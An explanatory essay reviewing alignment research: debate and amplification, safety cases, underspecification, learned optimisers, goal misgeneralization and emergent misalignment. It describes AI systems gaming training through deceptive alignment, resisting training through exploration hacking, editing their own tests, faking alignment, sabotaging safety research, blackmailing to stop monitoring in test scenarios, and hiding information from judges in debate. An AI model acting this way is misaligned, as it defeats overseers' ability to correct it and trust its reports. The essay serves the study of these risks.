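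Christiano argues that a good objective is enough in this setting. He first splits the total loss into the losses from separate decisions. Suppose acting well throughout would be worth 100. A mistake in the first decision lowers the best achievable result to 97, and a second mistake lowers it to 95. The total loss of 5 is the 3 from the first mistake plus the 2 from the second. If the objective measures each of these losses correctly, a learner with low regret on the objective also loses little overall. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but it retrains on the new cases before it does much harm.

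None of this works if a few mistakes can be decisive. In a million decisions, a 2% error rate allows 20,000 dishonest answers, which at $10 each cost at most $200,000. But a bound on average regret doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen, so all 20,000 could come in one week or concern the same critical project. If any one of them could give an attacker control of the computers, the average is the wrong measure, and the developer needs a separate argument about rare catastrophic failures.

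Low-stakes situations can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI could do huge damage there if people couldn't understand the steps, because things could get worse a little at a time. Low regret wouldn't prevent this, since the overseer would be scoring each step wrongly.

### Amplification as a chain of guarantees

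Iterated amplification needs a guarantee for every round of training. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a version in which a person H trains a question-answering model X:

1. H receives a question, breaks it into smaller questions one at a time, gets X's answer to each, and combines them into a final answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate how H chooses the smaller questions and combines the answers, so that H doesn't have to take part every time.
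3. The imitator works with X to answer many more questions.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly, without breaking the questions up.

All four processes run in parallel. X begins by answering at random, so at first it learns only what H can answer alone. Once X can answer simple questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those next.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. X learned almost as quickly as when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. Supervised learning took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question. The experiment does not show whether people can break up real problems this way.

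X has to be very accurate, because errors can compound from one round of learning to the next. Suppose each answer depends on three smaller answers, any wrong one spoils the result, and each round of learning adds errors on another 1% of questions. An error rate of 1% can become 4% in the next round (three times 1%, plus 1%), then 13%, then 40%. H may notice some of the errors, and the rates needn't grow this fast. But a score of 99% on held-out data in each round doesn't by itself guarantee that the whole chain is accurate. The training questions also have to include the smaller questions that H will ask, since good scores on other questions wouldn't show that X answers these well.

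### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe a game in which two AI systems see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. The systems then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and training pushes each system to win as often as it can.

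"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have chosen wrongly after any of the earlier statements, but each side has a reason to bring up whatever the other left out. The debate ends when one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind.

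Honesty is supposed to be the best strategy because, according to Irving and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They call this an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others. If it holds, they hope both sides will be honest at every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

A short debate can settle a very large question. For example, Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a million, and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. More generally, Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect play can settle any question in PSPACE, even though the judge can do only a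 modest amount of computation. PSPACE includes problems whose full solution could take an astronomical number of steps.

Debate needs the optimiser to guarantee low regret for both players. By a standard result about zero-sum games, if each player's average regret is at most 0.01, neither could gain more than 0.02 by changing its strategy against the other's average play, so average play is close to equilibrium. But each player's regret must be low compared with every strategy in its model class, including whichever one exposes the other player's lies, and that strategy may take far more computation than the players have.

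### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that debaters often lack this kind of knowledge. In the debates they ran between people on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose conclusion both sides knew was wrong, but neither side could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

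Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. Quick tests prove that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows how to find those factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would defeat debate, because a judge might learn that finding factors is hard and not count the honest side's failure against it. The arguments about physics worried them more, because they looked just like honest ones.

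Checking steps at random doesn't solve the problem, because if one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks a single step will miss it 99.9% of the time. The judge also can't reject every argument whose steps the other side doubts, because a dishonest debater can cast doubt on a sound argument too. Perfect play solves the problem in theory, but only if the debaters have unlimited computation.

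*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that such an argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

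### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the second player has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and predicts whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob is, but loses if she gets the direction wrong.

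Suppose Alice's argument has ten steps, and both players know that exactly one is false but not which one. Bob can give each step a 90% chance of being true and still give the whole argument no chance. If Alice picks a step and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She profits on average only if she can tell better than Bob where the mistake is.

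The main theorem makes two important assumptions about an honest Alice's argument. The first, provability, is that some strategy available to her answers the original question and every smaller question correctly. The second, stability, limits how much small errors can affect the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ (a different ρ from Christiano's) if, whenever each smaller answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. In a ten-step proof where every step is essential, ρ is 10. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority.

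Stability is necessary for the method to be useful but not for it to be safe. An honest side with only an unstable argument loses, but so does a dishonest one. This is progress on the original difficulty, but some correct answers, such as long mathematical proofs, still can't win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check such proofs instead. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a version from July 2026 corrects this.

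The theorem also requires the optimiser to get very close to equilibrium. With a stability of ρ and d levels of questions, the honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1). For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256, or about 0.004. An average regret of 0.01, which limited dishonest answers to 2% in the earlier example, is more than twice this payoff and so guarantees nothing. For the theorem to guarantee that more than 90% of answers are correct, training must come within about 0.00008 of equilibrium, and provability and stability may each fail on no more than about 0.008% of questions. Better bounds may be possible, but no one could confirm such a small gap from a training curve.

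Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the regret bound for gradient descent to prove that a good Bob exists who needs only moderately more computation than Alice. The procedure in the proof adjusts Bob's probabilities whenever Alice can tell them from the truth. Nobody can run it, because each step requires the correct answers. The proof therefore leaves open whether ordinary training will find such an estimator.

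### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an isolated datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and returns something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The danger is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. The safety case has four main claims.

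| Claim | What it concerns | Proposed support |
|---|---|---|
| Training has come close to a global equilibrium of the debate game | Optimiser | A proof that efficient players exist, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence of enough exploration |
| At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases | Objective | A proof about the debate rules, and tests of human judgement |
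| The error rate stays low while the system is in use | Optimiser | Continued training on the cases that come up |
| Mistakes at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome | The setting | Isolation, and an estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

To support the claim about equilibrium, the developer has to show that efficient players exist, that training has converged, and that it has converged close to the global equilibrium. Whether such players exist depends on the model class and the rules of the game, and theory can help to prove that they do. Whether gradient descent finds them is much less certain. Buhl and colleagues point to efficient methods for solving games small enough to write out in a table, but they accept that debate is too large for this.

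The claim about the objective uses an imaginary procedure, impractical to run, that would explore every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about each end point. The developer would try to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and then argue that those answers are mostly true. Judges' random mistakes should average out during training, but their shared biases won't. Some true conclusions may also rest on experience that an expert can't put into an argument, which matters in research because it depends heavily on taste.

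The objective can also leave the debater's behaviour partly open even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win in several ways and can choose between them for reasons unrelated to the question. In their mathematical model of an earlier debate protocol, the debater shifts its estimates by amounts too small to affect the outcome, and the pattern of shifts reveals information about something else. The amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A better optimiser wouldn't prevent this, because the winning strategies all get the same score. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent shifts over several rounds, which penalises some of these strategies.

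Continued training is supposed to keep the error rate low even when the agent's tasks differ from those in its earlier training. This is the low-stakes argument again, with the debate game as the objective.

The claim about the setting then depends on how many bad actions the agent takes in a run. If it takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are bad, it takes 10 bad actions on average. If successful sabotage needs 30, independent errors would reach that number less than once in a million runs. But a scheming system's errors might not be independent. It could average 1% over 100 runs by taking 1,000 bad actions in one run and none in the other 99. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, which average regret doesn't provide. Buhl and colleagues do assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and they plan to put each finished paper through several debates and use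 it only if it passes them all.

They don't think the whole argument is strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader criticism, contending that safety cases for AI alignment have moved away from established practice in industries such as aviation, where engineers use the safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. AI researchers have mostly used it to justify deploying a system they have already built. Even so, separating the claims is useful because it shows how much of the case depends on which model training finds.

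### Whether training explores enough

Buhl and colleagues call the lack of exploration guarantees "a major gap" in their sketch. They would need evidence that the model could not have found a better strategy than those it tried. This is hard because reinforcement learning scores only what the model does, whereas supervised learning can correct a model that would never have produced the right answer itself.

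Suppose an honest answer would score 1 and a dishonest one 0.6, but the model always gives the dishonest one. Its scores stay at 0.6 and training seems to have finished. Its regret is 0.4 per round, but nobody can tell from the scores, because the model never tries the honest answer. The same thing happens in debate if Bob never tries the counterargument that would expose Alice's false answer. Alice keeps winning, and the two appear to have reached an equilibrium.

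This can happen without any bad intention. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain argument and training samples 100,000 attempts, the argument has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments consistent with this, in which researchers varied how likely a model was to produce a target phrase before reinforcement learning began. The model quickly learned to earn the reward when the phrase was likely enough, but training failed when the model almost never produced the phrase and only the complete phrase was rewarded.

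The usual training methods offer little protection against missing an important answer. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration in common methods comes mainly from randomness in how the model picks its next word. *LAD* (2026) cites a growing body of research that finds that current training explores too little. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) treats it as an open question whether such training finds new behaviour or mostly makes a model better at what it could already do. Researchers have proposed many ways to encourage exploration, but a method that finds more good answers on average can still miss the one that matters.

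A capable model might also avoid some behaviour on purpose so that training can't reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned to resist reinforcement learning could do so. They also found that current leading models sometimes reason about holding back when they know enough about their training. These results come from test conditions and don't establish that any developer's ordinary training has failed for this reason.

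Buhl and colleagues see an advantage in stating the problem as one of missed reward, because a developer then doesn't have to define or detect scheming. The developer only has to show that the model isn't giving up a substantial amount of reward for any reason. But this helps only if the objective is sound. If the reward is flawed, a model that explores more may find more ways to cheat, as when a coding agent discovers that it can edit its own tests.

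One proposed check is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob against her. If Alice's reward falls substantially, Bob has found a reply he had been missing, and the earlier equilibrium was false. If it doesn't fall, the result is encouraging but much weaker evidence, because the new Bob started from the old one and may miss a reply for the same reason the old one did.

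## What the objective does not settle about the trained model

Poor exploration leaves a model with a lower score than it could have had, but a different problem remains even when the objective has no flaws and the optimiser returns a model with a perfect score. That score was measured on particular cases, and two models that got all of them right can behave very differently on others.

A fire alarm with a smoke sensor and a heat sensor is about the smallest example. Each sensor is either on or off, so there are four possible readings. A rule for the alarm specifies whether to ring at each reading, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, called the Boolean functions of two inputs. The training data cover three of the four readings.

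| Smoke | Heat | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | silent |
| off | on | ring |
| on | off | ring |
| on | on | not in the data |

Only two of the 16 rules get all three cases right. One is "ring if at least one sensor is on" and the other is "ring if exactly one sensor is on". Under the exactly-one rule, the alarm stays silent when there is both smoke and heat, which is when a fire is most likely. Both rules have a loss of zero, and more examples of the same three readings would never separate them.

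Because the data fit both rules, something else must determine which one training returns. It may be the model class. If every rule in the class gives each sensor a weight, adds up the weights of the sensors that are on and rings when the total exceeds some threshold, the class doesn't contain the exactly-one rule. If the class contains both rules, the result depends on inductive bias. Wijk's random search returns the either rule 90% of the time if the prior makes that rule nine times as likely as the exactly-one rule. If all 16 rules are equally likely, the search returns each of the two half the time, so the three correct answers give no information about the fourth case.

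The number of rules that fit the data doubles with each input combination missing from training. Ten on-off inputs have 1,024 possible combinations. If training covers 1,000 of them, a yes-or-no rule can give either answer on each of the remaining 24, so 2²⁴ rules, or about 16.8 million, fit the data perfectly. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many models score equally well in training but behave differently outside the data.

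How much this matters depends on what the model does in unfamiliar cases. A garbage-clearing robot that drove into a fence and stopped would be a benign failure. *Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment* illustrates a malign one with a robot whose designers run simulations until they find a design that removes all the garbage from a dump. In the nearest real dump, the robot removes the garbage by building tiny self-replicating machines that eat it and soon consume the earth. Building these machines is all the robot can do, so the example doesn't depend on superintelligence.

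The test in this story scored only whether the garbage was gone. If it had also scored the condition of the surrounding land, the design might have failed in simulation. The objective was therefore partly at fault, so the story is not a pure case of underspecification. Cases where the objective was right are clearer examples.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) explain why malign failures may persist as models improve. They describe a system that uses one learned component to predict the results of its plans and another to rate those results. Better predictions make the system less clumsy, but they also make it more effective at getting the wrong result if the ratings are biased.

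### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known argument that training could produce a system with the wrong goal. The argument concerns learned optimisers, which the paper calls mesa-optimisers. These are trained models that search through possible actions or plans for ones that do well by some standard represented inside the model. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because although people searched for a design that would keep water in, the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Whether a model is a learned optimiser depends on its inner structure, so a description of the training objective can't settle it.

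Their first premise is that powerful training may find such models. Suppose a model has to deal with N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own strategy. Training can put all its effort P into preparing ready-made strategies, or it can spend part of the effort, f(x), on building a model that does an amount x of searching for itself whenever it runs. The total effort that goes into each situation is then

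(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x, so x can be at most 100. With five kinds of situation, a model that uses only ready-made strategies gets 200 units of effort for each, while a model that relies entirely on its own search gets 100. With a hundred kinds, the ready-made strategies get only 10 units each, while search still gets 100. The more varied the tasks, the more training favours a model that searches.

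A preference for simple models may also favour learned optimisers, since a short general procedure for finding a path through any maze can replace a long list of turns. But this is a toy model, and Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions under which real training produces learned optimisers are very poorly understood. They thought that no system in 2019 contained a dangerous one. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses, and a model that stores a separate answer for every input cannot be a learned optimiser.

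The next premise is that the learned optimiser's goal need not match the objective, because training selects models by their outputs, not by their goals. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get the same score. They behave differently when the doors are blue and something else is red. Similarly, a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors will do well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again.

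Goals of this kind may even be easier for training to find than the intended one. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later, which takes much more computation than disliking pain.

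The last premise is that some learned optimisers may score well because a high score helps them reach some other goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and illustrate it with an agent on a small grid. The objective rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds. Training can change the agent after each of the first two rounds, but not later. If the agent goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal and it visits B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it visits B three times. An agent that understands this goes to A during training and scores as well as an agent whose goal is to reach A.

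For this to happen, the agent's goal must extend beyond the next change to its weights. The agent must also have some idea of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end at some point. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about how developers train them, so the second condition is probably the easiest to meet. The first is the least certain. Hubinger and colleagues didn't know when training would encourage such far-reaching goals, but thought it most likely when the task required planning from one round to the next.

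The argument therefore shows that its conclusion is possible, but the conclusion becomes less likely with each premise it depends on. It is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on scores. Once an agent behaves well in training for instrumental reasons, training does little to change its goal, because the goal no longer affects the score.

The terms outer and inner alignment, which Hubinger later used to judge proposals, come from this paper. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment concerns the gap between the objective and a learned optimiser's goal. Rewarding an agent for passing tests that it can edit is a failure of outer alignment, while the agent that seeks red things is a failure of inner alignment. The 2019 definition of inner alignment applies only to models that search for ways to achieve a goal, so it leaves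 out models that misbehave without such a search.

Ngo and colleagues define a goal more loosely. On their account, a model has a goal if it represents possible outcomes and which plans would lead to them, and consistently chooses plans that it predicts will lead to a favoured kind of outcome. A single network could do all this without containing a separate search procedure. They considered it an open question how far existing networks did so.

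### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments under Christiano's 2016 essay that a model trained on reward doesn't aim at reward. In his view, reward changes how the model thinks, so a wise choice of rewards ought to produce a mind that carries out human wishes. He was replying to Christiano's claim that people have no way to use reinforcement learning to carry out human wishes, only to optimise some concrete reward that is easy to calculate.

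Turner's point follows from how the training works. A high reward makes the model more likely to repeat the same behaviour in similar situations. Suppose an agent in a video game moves right and picks up a coin worth 10 points. The update may strengthen a tendency to approach coins, a tendency to move right, or both. Training does not require the agent to represent the 10 points or to have them as a goal.

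Christiano answered that he didn't think anyone knew how to choose rewards that would have the effect Turner described. He would welcome proposals if people argued for them or showed that they worked. He accepted that a system trained on reward need not be trying to get it, but Turner thought this revealed little about what goes on inside a model and so gave researchers little to act on.

Christiano didn't particularly object to describing rewards as updates to a model's thinking. But he saw a huge gap between claiming that those updates have unpredictable effects and having a working method for carrying out human wishes. Turner then decided he had probably misread the essay as saying that no practical method could be found. He agreed that nobody knows one yet.

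By the end they agreed that a model trained on reward need not adopt reward as its goal, and that nobody knows how to choose rewards that reliably produce the goals people want. Even a model trained with a flawless reward may therefore pursue some other goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a correctly specified reward. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The game generates a new level each time, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. In testing, the researchers placed the coin at random. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

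Counting coins can hide this, because the coin is often in the agent's way. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training data largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when they placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins placed anywhere. Both remedies depended on knowing which two features to separate. In a more complicated task, nobody may have thought of the feature the model has learned to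 follow.

In another test, Langosco and colleagues measured the inductive bias more directly. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The training data were consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape. The agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, so something in the network or the training procedure favoured colour.

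The agent may also not have a single goal. In the CoinRun system, the part that chose moves and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. The first favoured going right, while the second associated reward with a location.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a short further round of training, called fine-tuning, on programming requests paired with insecure code. The users in the data hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, stated falsehoods and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour like this, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

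Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the answers contained secure code. In the other, they contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment in their tests. The two models trained on insecure code, with and without a legitimate purpose in the requests, learned the same answers under the same scoring rule, so the difference in their behaviour must have come from the requests.

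Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it far from universal. They trained 12 open models twice each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. They also point out that the original rate of about 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

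When misalignment did appear, it usually came late. In both runs with DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the model showed no significant misalignment after 8 of the 40 training steps, although it had already learned at least 93% of the task. By the end, it completed a sentence about being betrayed with a plan to hunt the person down with a gun, while the version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. On this evidence, two models with the same data and nearly the same skill at the task can differ greatly in alignment because one trained for longer.

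Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well and was better aligned, but they didn't find a strong example. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's result, because stopping early usually reduces task performance slightly, whereas Zhang and colleagues were looking for models with a similar or lower loss.

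Very small details of the data can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover almost at once after training on a few good examples. Much of that recovery depended on the length of the responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They suspect that some reports of emergent misalignment reflect such surface features rather than a stable change in the model. That would be reassuring about the model's character, but it would not make its behaviour easier to predict from a summary of its training.

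Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can pass the usual tests and still be misaligned in situations that resemble its training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

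The same happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard questioning, but 22.3% of the time when the instructions also told it to format its answer as Python code. GPT-4.1 models trained on the control with a legitimate purpose also gave some misaligned answers, at a rate of 7.1% when the question came with a similar mention of a class, although GPT-4o barely showed this effect.

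### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

Betley and colleagues had chosen the insecure answers themselves. In November 2025, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the Anthropic models trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests and learned to cheat, then pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the training instructions said that such hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still hacked, but the broader misalignment largely failed to appear.

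Jose and Stastny checked the result with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. In one version of the instructions, they added that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

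They measured misalignment with an automated auditor and two scenarios, one in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one in which it could frame a colleague. Models that learned to hack without the added sentence became clearly more misaligned, while those that learned to hack with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. The result was therefore replicated in an independent experiment with five training runs for each condition.

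The benefit of inoculation doesn't hold everywhere. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculating instruction can become a trigger for misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. When the same instruction came with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own earlier outputs, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for models trained that way.

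A plausible explanation is that training strengthens whatever tendency produced the hack, and the instruction changes which tendency that is. Ending a program early is cheating if the user wants working code, but it is following instructions if the user has allowed it. Training may therefore strengthen a readiness to cheat in the first case and obedience in the second. This fits Turner's account of reward, although the experiments don't establish what happened inside the models.

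Whatever the explanation, the developers rewarded both versions of the model for passing these tests. Both learned to exploit the tests, but only one became broadly misaligned. A description of the objective that gives the scoring rule but leaves out the instructions would be the same for both versions.

### Does it matter how many models fit?

These cases bear on an old dispute about how likely training is to produce the intended model. Hubinger and colleagues gave an early version of what people now call a counting argument, which holds that if many goals fit the training data and only one is intended, most models that score well will have a wrong goal. For example, if the training data omit 24 of the possible combinations of ten on-off inputs, 16.8 million rules fit the data, but only one is right for every combination.

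The argument cannot be taken literally, because if training chose evenly among all the functions that fit the training data, a network trained to recognise dogs would do no better than guessing on new photographs. Networks do far better because training strongly favours some functions over others, and generally favours simple ones. Counting settings of the weights is also misleading, since a huge number of settings can compute nearly the same function.

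But a simple function need not be the intended one. CoinRun agents learned "go right", which is at least as simple as "go to the coin". A function that is simple for a network may also look strange to its designers. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the right label but that people don't notice. Tiny changes to a picture can disrupt these patterns and fool the classifier.

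Hubinger and colleagues had already combined counting with simplicity. They expected some wrong goals to be simpler than the right ones because there are many more wrong goals. Whether this makes the intended goal unlikely depends on how many wrong goals fit the data and how simple they are. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its prior probability, and the intended goal takes 100 bits. A wrong goal of 105 bits is then 1/32 as likely. If ten such goals are the only wrong ones that fit the data, the intended goal has a 76% chance. If there are a thousand, it has about a 3% chance. A single wrong goal of 90 bits, however, is 1,024 times as likely as the intended one.

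Counting the models that fit is therefore almost useless without an estimate of how strongly training favours each one. Nobody has such an estimate for the goals of a large network, so neither side can win the argument by appealing to simplicity in general.

Researchers also disagree about how predictable training is. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that a powerful AI's preferences might be so chaotic that two attempts at training would give different results. Some evidence suggests training is more predictable than that. Draxler and colleagues found in 2018 that the end points of separate training runs are often connected by paths along which the loss stays low. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that separately trained networks can learn very similar internal representations. Langosco and colleagues' agents also learned the wrong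 goal consistently across runs.

Fine-tuned language models look less regular. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, they added an instruction about role-playing to stop the persona from spreading. They then tested the resulting models with a different instruction, "When roleplaying, be funny!" Models from some training runs never produced answers claiming to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the chance elements in training.

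Regularity would make mistakes easier to find in advance, though it wouldn't make the intended result more likely. If a small experiment reliably produces the same wrong goal as a large one, researchers can discover the problem before it is dangerous. But they have to test every finished model separately if two runs of the same training procedure can differ as much as the role-playing models did.

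### What pretraining adds

The bias towards simple functions is only part of a modern model's inductive bias. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode what the model learned in pretraining, and gradient descent usually ends near its starting point.

For example, suppose an agent rates each direction by adding w₁ if the coin is that way and w₂ if the end of the level is that way. The correct rating is 1 for the direction of the coin and 0 for any other. In training, the coin is always at the end, so the agent always adds both weights or neither, and every pair with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has a loss of zero. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

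| Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Final weights (w₁, w₂) | Choice when the coin is not at the end |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | undecided |
| (0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | the coin |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) | the end of the level |

All three agents have the same model class, scoring rule, data and final loss. Their starting weights alone determine what they do when the coin moves. A pretrained model starts with billions of weights that already associate some ideas with others, so training it on one behaviour may also produce other behaviours associated with it.

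Jose and Stastny showed that developers can create such an association. They first trained Llama on about 19,000 synthetic documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. They then taught the model to hack with the same reinforcement learning as before. Afterwards it gave consequence-based reasons for its answers to ethical questions much more often. The documents alone didn't have this effect, and neither did learning to hack without them.

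Removing an association was much harder. The researchers wrote about 56,000 other documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. After training on them, the model spoke well of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. The researchers think that ordinary pretraining had already linked hacking with bad behaviour, and that the new documents may have strengthened the link. They used one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better-written collection of documents might have worked.

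Other results suggest that much of the outcome is in place before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before any narrow training, and from this they could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which narrow fine-tuning produced emergent misalignment with all four versions of the pretraining data, including the version that had the least misalignment to begin with.

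Language models also pick up decency from human text during pretraining, as Byrnes notes. But the same text contains detailed portrayals of liars and villains, which later training can accidentally draw on. It is also hard to add good associations that last. Jose and Stastny cite OpenAI work in which the benefits of adding documents about alignment often didn't survive later training.

### Whether three parts are enough

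Formally, the description of training as f = Opt(M, L, D) has room for everything that made a difference in these experiments. The instructions that accompany a task are part of the data D. The starting weights, the order of the examples, the number of steps and the random seed are all settings of the optimiser. A fuller version would be

f = Opt(M, L, D; w₀, order, steps, seed),

where w₀ stands for the starting weights. In a fine-tuned model, w₀ is itself the result of an earlier training run with its own objective and data, so a complete description has to include the model's whole training history.

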